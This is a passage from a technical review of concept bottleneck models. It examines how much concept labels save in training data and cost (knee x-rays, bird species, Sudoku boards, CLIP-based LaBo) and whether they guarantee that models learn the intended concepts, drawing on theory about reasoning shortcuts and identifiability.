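| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard model without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Multitask model | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Like the CBM, the standard model in the fourth row has a layer with as many units as there are concepts, but it was trained without concept labels. Removing that layer made almost no difference on either task, so reducing the image to ten numbers doesn't improve grading by itself.

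On the knee task, adding concept prediction as a side task (the multitask model) cut the error from 0.441 to 0.425, about 70% of the improvement that the sequential and joint CBMs achieved. The remaining 0.007 is smaller than the multitask model's variation between runs (two standard deviations are 0.010), so the bottleneck may have contributed nothing. On the bird task, the multitask model's error rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the standard model's, but the best CBM's was 2.4 points higher, so the bottleneck more than cancelled the benefit of the labels.

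The network seems to learn something from the concept labels that it doesn't learn from the grades. When Koh and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the ten findings from the standard model's internal layers, the average error was 0.68 standard deviations. The CBMs' error was about 0.53.

These comparisons all use the full training set. The linear theory predicts that the bottleneck's benefit shrinks as data accumulate, so a CBM could still beat a multitask model when both are trained on 5,000 x-rays, even though the two perform about equally when trained on 21,000. Settling this would require measuring the multitask model's performance at the same sample sizes as the CBM's.

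### Why the birds gained less

One possible reason is that the bird labels are assigned per species, while the knee labels are mostly assigned per x-ray. An x-ray's findings therefore add information beyond its grade, whereas a bird's species determines all 112 of its concept labels. The concept labels for the whole bird dataset fit in a table of 200 species by 112 concepts, or 22,400 entries, however many photographs there are.

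Such a table shows which species share features, which could help when there are few photographs. That would fit the joint CBM's small lead on small samples. But extra photographs add no concept information beyond the table, whereas a new x-ray usually adds some.

This explanation is an inference, and the two tasks differ in other ways. The knee concepts suit their task unusually well, and the bird model chooses among 200 species, while the knee model grades on a four-point scale. One could test the explanation by replacing each x-ray's findings with the typical findings for its grade, then repeating the sample-size experiment. If the saving disappeared, the detail in the instance-level labels was probably responsible for it.

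The opposite test, giving the bird model instance-level labels, is harder to run because the available labels are poor. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the crowdworkers' 312 answers about each photograph instead of the photograph itself, and it classified the species correctly only 47.4% of the time.

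### What the labels cost

The knee CBM matched the standard model with a quarter of the training x-rays, but it needed more labels. Its 5,335 x-rays need one grade and ten findings each, or 58,685 labels in total. The standard model needs 21,340 x-rays with one grade each. The CBM therefore saves 16,005 x-rays but uses 37,345 more labels. If all labels cost the same, the CBM is cheaper only when obtaining an x-ray costs more than $37{,}345/16{,}005\approx2.3$ times as much as a label.

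More generally, suppose an image costs $A$, its final label costs $B$, and each of $k$ concept labels costs $b$. If the CBM needs a fraction $r$ of the images, it is cheaper when

$$r\,(A+B+kb)<A+B,\qquad\text{i.e. when}\qquad b<\frac{1-r}{rk}\,(A+B).$$

For the knees, $r=0.25$ and $k=10$, so a concept label has to cost less than 30% of the combined price of an x-ray and its grade. The answer depends heavily on the numbers:

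| Case | Concept labels pay if an image costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10 concepts, a quarter of the images | 2.3 final labels |
| The same, but a concept label costs half as much as a final label | 0.7 final labels |
| 18 concepts, a quarter of the images | 5 final labels |
| 10 concepts, half of the images | 9 final labels |

The row with 18 concepts is realistic because the Osteoarthritis Initiative's radiologists scored 18 findings. Koh and colleagues discarded eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, because including such rare findings made the grades less accurate. Someone labeling a new dataset might have to pay for labels on all 18 before learning which ten to keep.

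On the other hand, a grade in this study cost more than most findings, because two radiologists assessed each x-ray for the grade and the two joint-space findings, while only one assessed it for the other eight. The standard model therefore needed 2 readings per x-ray and the CBM needed 14, not counting those by a third reader who settled disagreements. The break-even price of an x-ray is then the cost of two readings, or one grade.

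Koh and colleagues suggest trading more labels per image for fewer images is most attractive in medicine. Collecting another example may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an image can note a few more findings at little extra cost. The trade is least attractive when images are plentiful and labelling is the main expense. If x-rays were free, the CBM would cost 2.75 times as much as the standard model.

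Filling in 22,400 class-level labels from a field guide would take far less work than asking crowdworkers 312 questions about each of 11,788 photographs, which comes to almost 3.7 million answers. But on the bird dataset, the class-level labels only slightly reduced the number of training photographs needed.

### Checking Sudoku boards

The gap is much wider in a task from *Measuring What Matters*, a set of synthetic tests for CBMs. The model must classify a picture of a filled-in Sudoku board, partly printed and partly handwritten, as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if its cells contain the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true.

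The dataset had 1,000 boards, half of them valid. The models could defer uncertain boards to a human, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they did answer. Under this requirement, the CBM could answer 79.8% of boards, compared with 2.6% for an end-to-end network trained without concept labels. On blurrier pictures, the figures were 58.8% and 4.3%. These are averages over ten runs, and the standard errors (at most 6 points) are much smaller than the gaps.

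*Measuring What Matters* suggests that the CBM does better because it can learn to detect each violation separately from the rule that combines them. The form of that rule matters too, because one failed condition makes the board invalid regardless of the other 26, and the final label then contains no information about them. For example, swapping two different numbers within a column of a valid board leaves the column correct but gives two rows a repeated digit. The end-to-end network gets only the label "invalid" for a picture with 81 cells and has to infer what is wrong. The CBM's labels show which two rows are invalid and that the other seven are valid.

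In the terms of Altabaa and colleagues' theorem, a bad candidate model is wrong about some concept far more often than about the answer. A network that always failed to detect errors in row 5 would still classify all such swapped boards correctly, because a second row is always broken too. The fault would therefore never show up against the final labels, but it would show up against the label for row 5 on every board where that row was bad. It would matter as soon as the model was given a board with a different kind of error.

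Requiring many conditions also makes a CBM fragile. If each concept predictor is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of boards and the errors are independent, the model gets at least one concept wrong on a fraction $1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$ of boards, which is 24% when $\epsilon=1\%$. Getting all 27 concepts right on 99% of boards would require each predictor to have an error rate of at most about 0.04%. The CBM in the experiment got at least one concept wrong on about a quarter of boards at the higher resolution and on more than half with the blurrier pictures. It met the 99% target by giving no answer when its scores were uncertain.

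The strict target also makes the end-to-end network look worse than a plain accuracy score might. A network can be right about most boards and still fail to identify a group on which it is right 99% of the time. The experiment used only one dataset size, so it doesn't show how many more boards the end-to-end network would need to catch up.

The CBM had 28 labels per board and the competing model had one, so they weren't compared at equal labelling effort either. But the extra labels might add little work here, because a person already has to check all 27 conditions before declaring a board valid and would only need to write down the results. *Measuring What Matters* expects the finding to carry over to checking official documents, where a form is acceptable only if every mandatory section is complete. It may not carry over to tasks that don't require every condition to hold. In the same benchmark's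 robot-classification task, where several body parts each contribute some evidence, the end-to-end network was more accurate than the CBM until a simulated user corrected the concepts.

### Starting from a network that already knows the words

The knee, bird and Sudoku experiments all relied on concept labels for training images. CBMs built on CLIP don't need these labels, because a language model can write descriptions of each class and CLIP can score images against them. Only the label predictor needs training, so these models seem well suited to learning from a handful of images.

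Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a well-known example called LaBo. They had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, split these into short phrases, and deleted the class names. An algorithm then picked 50 phrases per class, favouring phrases that distinguish the class from others and that don't repeat each other. CLIP's match scores for all these phrases are the concept scores, and a linear layer turns them into a prediction. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features. Averaged over 11 datasets, the accuracies were:

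| Training images per class | Linear classifier | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 79.1% |
| All | 87.4% | 85.7% |

LaBo is far ahead with one image per class, level with four, and behind from eight onwards. This is the crossover that the theory predicts for a concept set that misses part of the label. (Yang and colleagues tuned LaBo on a separate development set, so even the "one image" model depended on more labelled images than that.)

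Much of LaBo's early lead probably comes from its initial weights. Before training, Yang and colleagues give each class extra weight on the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it. LaBo can then make reasonable predictions before seeing any labelled image, by picking the class whose phrases best match the image. The linear classifier starts with no information about the classes. Replacing LaBo's initial weights with random ones hurt performance most when there were few training images.

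A better comparison would also give the competing method some text. CLIP can classify images without any training images by comparing them with the class names. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Waffling around for Performance* that a standard version of CLIP identifies 51.3% of the birds this way. Using the same version of CLIP, LaBo identified 35.1% after training on one photograph per species and 55.7% after five. So on this dataset, CLIP was more accurate with only the species' names than LaBo was with GPT-3's descriptions and one photograph per species. Names don't help with classes that were absent from CLIP's training data.

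LaBo also differs from the models in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theorem, which favours small concept sets when data are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo's average accuracy was 41.9% with one phrase per class, which was worse than the linear classifier, and 63.0% with 50 phrases. The theorem assumes that the label predictor learns from scratch, so each extra concept adds a weight to learn. In LaBo, each phrase starts out connected to its class, so an extra phrase can help before the model has learned anything about it.

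Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found the pattern they predicted in their own experiments. They had GPT-4 propose concepts, used CLIP to score images for each concept, and trained a linear label predictor from scratch on the scores. With 40 to 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), they compared sets of 20, 30 and 50 concepts, and found that smaller sets did better with little data and larger ones with more. On three other datasets (birds, food and textures), their CBM beat a linear classifier on CLIP's features with fewer than ten images per class, but fell behind with more.

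There are two reasons to discount the size of these gains. First, the concepts were chosen by testing candidates on a split of the CIFAR-10 training set. If that means the full training set, the CBM fitted to 40 images had already benefited indirectly from tens of thousands of labels. Second, the CIFAR-10 models used an exact linear regression, apparently without any penalty on large weights. Such a regression does badly when there are more features than examples, which favors a CBM with 20 concepts over a classifier that uses CLIP's much larger image embedding. When Yang and colleagues tuned a penalty for their linear classifier, it caught up at about four images per class instead of ten.

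### Random words and Roman law

If the meaning of the concepts is what helps, meaningless concepts should do worse. Several groups have checked this.

Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-3's bird descriptions with random groups of one to five English words. With 512 concepts, the random words gave the same accuracy as the descriptions. Accuracy with the random words fell only slightly with 256 concepts, but sharply with 64.

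Linear algebra mostly explains this. CLIP represents an image here as a vector $v$ with 512 entries, and its score on a concept is essentially the dot product of $v$ with that concept's text vector. If the text vectors are the rows of a matrix $T$, the concept scores are $Tv$. When $T$ has 512 linearly independent rows, $v$ can be recovered exactly from $Tv$, so any linear classifier on the image features has an equivalent on the concept scores. The text vectors of random words point in nearly unrelated directions, so 512 of them preserve almost all the information in $v$. The model is then equivalent to a linear classifier on CLIP's features, with the extra step of computing concept scores. LaBo uses 10,000 phrases for the birds, far more than this requires.

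When a concept set is small, the meaning of the concepts affects accuracy. Yan and colleagues reached 60.3% accuracy on the birds with 32 well-chosen descriptions, compared with 65.2% for 312. But they found the 32 by training on the bird labels first, then looking up the descriptions closest to what the model had learned. Their result shows that a short list of meaningful concepts can be enough, but not that someone with few labelled photographs could find the list.

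Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same problem in CBMs that learn a linear concept predictor. If the concept predictor multiplies the image features by a matrix $W_c$ and the label predictor multiplies the result by $W_f$, the whole model computes $W_fW_cv$, which is a single linear map. On a 100-class set of everyday photographs, such models were over 85% accurate with random strings of letters as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept predictor, switching to irrelevant concepts cost about 25 points. A non-linear predictor therefore makes accuracy a better test of whether the concepts are relevant. (Their set of random strings had 2,500 entries, more than the 2,048 features of the image network, so the linear model had no real bottleneck.)

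Roth and colleagues tested CLIP without giving it any training images. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to the class names raised its average accuracy on eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.56%, and adding random words and characters instead raised it to 58.57%. They think most of the gain comes from averaging over many slightly different prompts. With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions beat the random ones by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Adding the general category of a dataset's images, such as birds or food, helped more than the detailed descriptions, raising the average to 58.96%.

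These controls show that a CBM with hundreds or thousands of random words as concepts could match a linear classifier on the full dataset. Such a match is therefore not evidence that a CBM's concepts are useful, although it is a common argument for CBMs.

LaBo's lead with one or two images per class still stands, because none of the controls reproduces it. Roth and colleagues kept the class name in every prompt, Tapli and colleagues didn't restrict the number of images, and Yan and colleagues varied the number of words. Random words also couldn't supply LaBo's starting weights, because nothing connects a random word to a particular bird. But LaBo saves training examples by using GPT-3's written knowledge of the classes. Nobody labelled any images with concepts, so the lead is little evidence of whether such labelling is worthwhile.

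### When the concept labels are scarce

The cost calculation for the knee x-rays assumed that every training image has all ten concept labels. Labelling only some of the images would be cheaper, but this would help only if the model remained accurate.

Huang and colleagues tried this on the bird photographs with three models. One was a plain CBM. Another was a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The third, LDCBM, is a CBM trained with their penalty that sorts the network's filters into groups. The percentages below are task accuracy, i.e. the share of birds that the model identified:

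| Model | All concept labels | 20% of them | 10% of them | Share of accuracy kept with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 65.3% | 24.1% | 10.4% | 16% |
| CEM | 68.8% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 86% |
| LDCBM | 68.7% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 92% |

When the plain CBM collapsed, its concept accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 85.5%. Most attributes are absent from any given species, so a model can score well on concepts by mostly predicting "absent". To identify one species out of 200, it must also correctly predict the few attributes that are present.

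Huang and colleagues attribute LDCBM's resilience to its more orderly filters. They may be right, but each figure comes from one training run on one dataset, and three models are too few to establish what causes the difference.

It is also unclear whether LDCBM uses the remaining concept labels efficiently. It trains on the species label of every photograph, and a network can learn to identify birds from those alone. Koh and colleagues' standard model, though a different network, identified 82.5% of the birds without any concept labels. With fewer concept labels to keep each score tied to its concept, LDCBM could maintain its task accuracy by encoding the species in the scores, which is leakage. The vectors in a CEM can encode even more information about the species. If leakage explains how these models keep their accuracy, the plain CBM's collapse is surprising, because it also trains on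 the species labels. That collapse may be due as much to the training settings as to the missing concept labels.

To test whether scarce concept labels still save training examples, an experiment would have to vary the number of images as well. Suppose the knee CBM could match the standard model with a quarter of the x-rays and concept labels on only a tenth of those. Each x-ray would then have two labels on average, so the CBM would need half as many labels as the standard model, and concept labels would be worth collecting even if x-rays cost nothing. Huang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this would work, because they kept all the photographs and removed only concept labels.

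## Do concept labels ensure that a model learns the intended concepts?

A model can give correct answers while using the wrong concepts. Two of Huang and colleagues' models stayed accurate with few concept labels, but this doesn't show that their concept scores still measured black wings or red bellies.

### Two images and one rule

Suppose each input is a pair of images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The label $y=c_1$ XOR $c_2$ is 1 if the digits $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ and 0 if they match. The model has this rule built in and uses one concept predictor for both images, so it only has to learn to tell a 0 from a 1. The training data include the labels $y$ but no concept labels.

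A predictor that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every label right:

| Digits shown | Flipped reading | True XOR | XOR of flipped reading | True AND | AND of flipped reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More training pairs can't expose the mistake, because the flipped predictor is right about all of them. But if someone reuses the predictor for another task, such as $c_1$ AND $c_2$, it is right about only half of the pairs.

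One concept label is enough to rule out the flipped solution. A shared predictor that gives all images of the same digit the same label has only four options: read both digits correctly, flip them (call each 0 a 1 and each 1 a 0), call everything a 0, or call everything a 1. The last two always give $y=0$, so the task labels rule them out. The first two disagree on every image, so labelling a single image of a 1 rules out the flip.

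Without that label, the data don't favor either reading. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the term "confusion set" for concept values that the task labels can't separate, and argues that a model should spread its probability evenly over such a set, which here would mean 50% for each reading. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in practice, models tend to assign very high probability to incorrect concept values.

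The number of concept labels needed depends on the rule. If the label were the sum $c_1+c_2$, the model would need none, because two 0s add up to 0 and two 1s add up to 2, which already fixes the reading of each digit. (With finite data the guarantee is weaker, since a small label error $e$ limits the concept error only to the order of $\sqrt e$.)

Whether labels rule out unintended concepts also depends on the network. A network that sees both images at once can treat each of the four pairs of digits differently, and two readings of each pair give the right XOR. That makes $2^4=16$ solutions, 15 of them wrong. Labelling both digits in one pair leaves eight solutions. Ruling out every wrong solution requires labels for all four pairs.

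A reasoning shortcut is a solution that predicts the task labels correctly but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts. The concepts are identifiable if the training data and objective allow only one solution, apart from harmless relabelling.

Marconato and colleagues give a more worrying example than XOR. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its model can classify both as "red light" and still stop the car every time it should. If engineers then reuse the model in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

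### Counting the wrong solutions

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed how to count reasoning shortcuts when the label rule is known. It assumes that concept values $c$ and a style $s$ (such as handwriting) produce an image, and that the image uniquely determines $c$. A fixed rule $\beta$ gives the label, $y=\beta(c)$.

If a concept predictor always reads the same concept values in the same way, a map $\alpha$ from true values to predicted values describes it completely. The correct predictor has $\alpha(c)=c$. Let $T$ be the set of concept combinations in the training data. The number of maps that get every training label right is

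$$N=\sum_{\alpha}\;\prod_{c\in T}\mathbf 1\big[\beta(\alpha(c))=\beta(c)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One of these maps is correct, so there are $N-1$ shortcuts. The count falls if the rule separates more combinations, if the training data include more of them, or if the network's design permits fewer maps.

Training data that contain every combination of concept values don't always ensure that a model learns the intended concepts. For example, the concepts might be three bits, and the label whether the number of 1s is odd. A model can map each of the eight combinations to any of the four with the same label and still predict the label correctly, so $N=4^8=65{,}536$ even when the training data contain all eight.

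Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model, in which a neural network predicts concepts and a logical rule constrains how they relate to the label. In the first task, the networks received bits rather than images, and the training data included every combination of bits. All 30 models of each kind learned to predict the labels almost perfectly, but all of them did so through a shortcut, using concepts other than the intended ones. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the training data, between 83% and 100% of the models learned a shortcut.

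Making the models treat each bit or digit separately reduced the figure to 0% on both tasks. A shared predictor can't swap 0 and 1 without getting the labels wrong, because flipping all three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd. On the addition task, it must read a 7 as 7 because a pair of 7s has to add up to 14.

This protection disappears when the training data leave out too much. In another test, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The models scored between 85% and 99% on the sums and below 1% on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms.)

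In a smaller example from the 2025 overview, the only training sums are $4+5=9$ and $3+2=5$. A shared predictor can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Labelling one image as a 5 also fixes the reading of 4, because $9-5=4$. It doesn't fix 2 or 3, which never appear in a sum with 4 or 5. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes this as a disconnected graph, where each separate part can have a wrong solution. For sums like these, one concept label in each connected part is enough to fix all the digits in it.

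A second task can sometimes replace concept labels. When Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained models on the products of digits as well as their sums, the concept scores rose from about 0% with sums alone to between 98% and nearly 100%. But even with two tasks, more than one reading of the digits can fit the training data. With the training pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), swapping 4 with 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, so the model would still need a concept label or another training pair, although the 2025 overview gives these pairs as a case in which sums and products together allow only the correct reading.

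### What concept labels settle

Suppose annotators label the concepts in a set $I$, and their labels cover a set $S$ of concept combinations. Marconato and colleagues proved that the number of maps that fit these concept labels perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\;\prod_{c\in S}\;\prod_{i\in I}\mathbf 1\big[\alpha_i(c)=c_i\big].$$

If the labels cover every concept in every possible combination, only the correct map remains. The formula does not constrain which concepts the model predicts for a combination the labels miss. Also training on the task label may rule out some of the remaining maps, as the XOR example showed.

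$k$ yes-or-no concepts have $2^k$ possible combinations. The ten knee findings have 1,024 combinations if each is treated as present or absent. The 112 bird attributes have about $5\times10^{33}$, but the class-level labels cover at most 200 of them, one for each species. So even a perfect fit to those labels doesn't determine which attributes a model will predict for a bird with a crow's wings and a robin's breast.

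The proposition covers every map that an unrestricted network could learn. A real network tends to assign similar images the same concepts, so a label on one combination usually affects its predictions for others. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a method that relies on this tendency. The method averages the network's internal representations of a concept's labelled examples to get a "prototype", then assigns each new image to the concept with the nearest prototype.

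One labelled example per concept raised the concept score of DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, from 4% to 96% on the task with only even or only odd pairs. On a logic puzzle with coloured shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%. The count of the remaining shortcuts assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters in the network's representation. If they don't, a label on one image may not carry over to the others.

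Driving scenes are harder. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues used a dataset of dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left:

| Training of DeepProbLog | Action score (F1) | Concept score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Actions and concepts | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Concept predictor trained on concepts alone | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three points. The concept score was no higher when the predictor trained on concept labels alone, so interference from the action labels doesn't explain why that score stayed near 60%.

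Part of the reason is that some labels were wrong. In many scenes where the car could turn left, annotators marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent, and the models learned to predict them as absent. Concept labels train a model's concept scores to match what the annotators recorded, even if that differs from what the concept's name means.

### When the model also learns the rule

The neuro-symbolic models were given the label rule, but a CBM has to learn its label predictor. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this difference in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

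Some differences between the learned and true concepts are harmless. If a model swaps 0 and 1 but its label predictor swaps them back, every answer is right, and anyone who finds the swap can undo it. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept a solution if each learned concept matches one true concept, perhaps in a different order or with its values renamed, and the label predictor reverses those changes before applying the true rule. A model that fits the training data perfectly without meeting this standard has learned a "joint reasoning shortcut", in which the concepts, the rule or both may be wrong.

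Their identifiability theorem has four conditions:

- The image determines the true concept values.
- The concept values determine the label.
- Suppose two concept combinations lead to different labels. The label predictor must be less certain about a mixture of the two than about whichever one it is more certain of alone. Bortolotti and colleagues call this "extremality". It doesn't hold for every CBM, but they show that it holds for several popular designs.
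- No map from true to predicted concepts, paired with a fixed label rule, forms a joint shortcut.

If all four conditions hold, every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule. The third condition matters because a model can output probabilities instead of definite concept values. Without this condition, a mixture of wrong solutions might fit the data even though no single wrong solution does.

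The fourth condition is hard to meet. In one task, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, using only a few small digits. Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts for this task when the model is given the rule and about 100,000 when it has to learn it.

Counting the possible readings of the digits 0 to 3 shows where the difference comes from. When the rule is known, the model can read each even digit as either even digit and each odd digit as either odd digit, which gives 16 readings. It can also read every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even, which gives another 16. Swapping the two images doubles the total to 64, including the correct reading.

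A model that learns the rule can use just two of the four digit values, one for even and one for odd. Its answers then depend on only 4 of the 16 entries in the table that gives a label for each pair of digits. The other 12 entries can hold either label, so each such way of reading the digits is compatible with $2^{12}=4{,}096$ rules. Most of the 100,000 solutions are of this kind. The unused entries cause no errors in training, but they can give wrong answers if the model later reads an unfamiliar image as one of the unused digits.

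Bortolotti and colleagues then trained several models without concept labels and matched the learned concepts to the true ones afterwards. When the label was the sum of two digits, a task that has no joint shortcuts, a CBM scored 0.98 on the labels, 0.99 on the concepts and 1.00 on the rule. When the label was only whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90, 0.09 and 0.54. Every other model they tried on that task also scored well on the labels and poorly on the concepts. The best concept score was 0.49, and DeepProbLog scored only 0.43 even though it had the correct rule.

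### Correct digits and a wrong rule

Another experiment tested a CBM that did receive concept labels. The training data had pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd followed by even. The test used the missing combination, even followed by odd.

A simple shortcut fits all the training pairs. The model maps odd digits to 1 and even digits to 0, then subtracts the second number from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for odd followed by even. For even followed by odd, it gives −1, which isn't a valid answer.

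Bortolotti and colleagues varied two kinds of supervision: concept labels, which give the digits in each image, and rule examples, which train the label predictor directly on true digits and their labels.

| Concept labels | Rule examples | Label score (F1), familiar pairs | Label score (F1), new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
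| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The third row shows a CBM trained with labels for every concept in every image. The concept labels stop the model from reducing each digit to odd or even, but no training pair shows the correct label for an even digit followed by an odd one. The label predictor can therefore give any answer for that combination without losing training accuracy.

The same thing can happen when two concepts nearly always occur together. Even if a model predicts both correctly, its label predictor can rely on either one, and you can't tell from the training data whether it relies on the one that matters.

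The result in the last row is encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. If the rule examples contained only the familiar kinds of pair, they didn't determine the answer for the new kind either, and the network must have extrapolated correctly. When Bortolotti and colleagues gave the learned rule the true digits for new pairs, its score averaged only 0.69 and varied widely between runs, so the rule was less reliable than the label score of 0.97 suggests.

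Rule examples require no extra labelling once the images have concept labels. Independent training already uses them, and a jointly trained CBM could too if its loss included an extra term.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tried methods that need no further labels. One makes the model reconstruct the image from its concepts, which should discourage it from merging different digits. Another encourages it to use all concept values equally often. A third, contrastive learning, trains it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. On the odd-or-even task, concept labels improved both the concepts and the rule, but adding these methods improved neither further. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging digits, but didn't get the model to assign them the right values.

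### Naming features that a network has already learned

In these experiments, the concept labels had to both make the network separate the concepts and identify which was which. If a network has already learned a separate feature for each concept, labels are needed only to match each feature to its concept. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, worked out how many labelled examples that takes.

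One approach starts from causal representation learning, a family of methods that try to recover the variables behind the data without concept labels, often using extra structure such as the order of video frames. At best, these methods recover the variables in an unknown order and on unknown scales. Let $M_1,\dots,M_d$ be the recovered features. Each concept depends on just one of them, plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

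For each concept, Fokkema and colleagues fit a regression on all $d$ features, with a penalty that sets a feature's coefficients to zero unless it improves the fit enough. They then pair concepts with features so that the total size of the matching coefficients is as large as possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every coefficient vector is within $E$ of its true value if the number of labelled examples is at least

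$$n=\frac{64\,b^2\sigma^2\Big(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\Big)}{E^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of terms used to transform each feature ($p=1$ means simple rescaling), and $b$ is a constant that grows with the permitted correlation between features. Matching concepts to features correctly requires $E$ to be less than half the size of the true coefficients. Halving $E$ takes four times as many examples, but the number of examples needed depends only logarithmically on the number of features.

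For example, let $p=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, with true coefficients of size 1 and correlations between features of at most 0.036. The formula gives about 2,500 examples for 10 features and 3,500 for 100. But each example has a label for every concept, so the total number of labels rises from about 25,000 to 350,000.

In practice, matching often took far fewer examples. These are the shares of concepts that the linear version of the method matched to the wrong feature:

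| Data and source of the features | 10 examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic data, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Images of 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows use the same data, so the difference comes from the features. DMS-VAE's features needed 20 examples, while iVAE's still produced some errors with 1,000.

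A feature can also match the right concept but measure it poorly. With 10,000 examples, the iVAE features matched the right concepts but explained only 28% of their variation, compared with 77% for the DMS-VAE features. More labels would hardly have helped, because the iVAE figure barely changed between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the representation already separates the concepts perfectly. This is itself an identifiability assumption, so the result doesn't show how to obtain such features from ordinary photographs. If a network has merged two concepts, renaming them cannot separate them. For example, renaming can easily fix a predictor that swaps 0 and 1, but not one that reads both 2 and 4 as 0.

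The second assumption is that no two features have a correlation above about 0.07. Many real concepts are much more strongly correlated, such as the colours of a bird's wings and tail. The method still worked in tests with higher correlations, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases. Fokkema and colleagues also give a version that allows more flexible relations between features and concepts, but they prove only that its matching becomes correct as the number of examples grows without limit. They give no formula for how many examples are enough.

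### Cues that always accompany a concept

The identifiability theorems of Marconato, Bortolotti and their colleagues describe a model that fits unlimited data from the training distribution. They don't cover inputs that never occur in that distribution.

Fokkema and colleagues mention a model that learns to associate cows with mountains because its training photographs come from Switzerland. In an extreme version, every photograph of a cow includes a mountain and no other photograph does. A cow detector and a mountain detector then give the same output on every training image, so they have the same loss. Labelling every image for "cow" doesn't help, because each label is also correct for "mountain". Their outputs differ only on images that contain one without the other, such as a cow on a beach, and the training data include no such images.

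The analysis by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that an image's style can vary but is independent of the concepts. Handwriting may satisfy this assumption, since people with untidy handwriting write all ten digits. The look of a clinic's x-rays doesn't satisfy it if bone spurs are more common among that clinic's patients.

When the link between cue and concept has exceptions, unlimited data would separate the two, but a real dataset may not. If one photograph in 1,000 shows cows without mountains or mountains without cows, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no such photograph. A mountain detector would then fit every concept label in the sample.

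## Why did concept bottlenecks cope better with changed backgrounds in bird photographs?

Koh and colleagues trained models on photographs that paired each of 200 bird species with a particular type of background, then tested them with the pairings changed. The concept bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the standard model. Koh and colleagues attributed this to several species sharing each concept, which is only part of the explanation.

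### Moving the birds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds from the bird photographs they had used before, which come with an outline of each bird. They cut out every bird and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. In the training set, each species has a randomly chosen type of scene that no other species shares. For example, every black-billed cuckoo is on a forest path. For the test set, they shuffled the pairs of species and scenes, so the cuckoos appear in coffee shops instead.

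Shuffling the backgrounds turns a useful cue into a misleading one. A model that has learned to identify birds by their scenes will mistake a cuckoo in a coffee shop for whichever species appeared in coffee shops during training.

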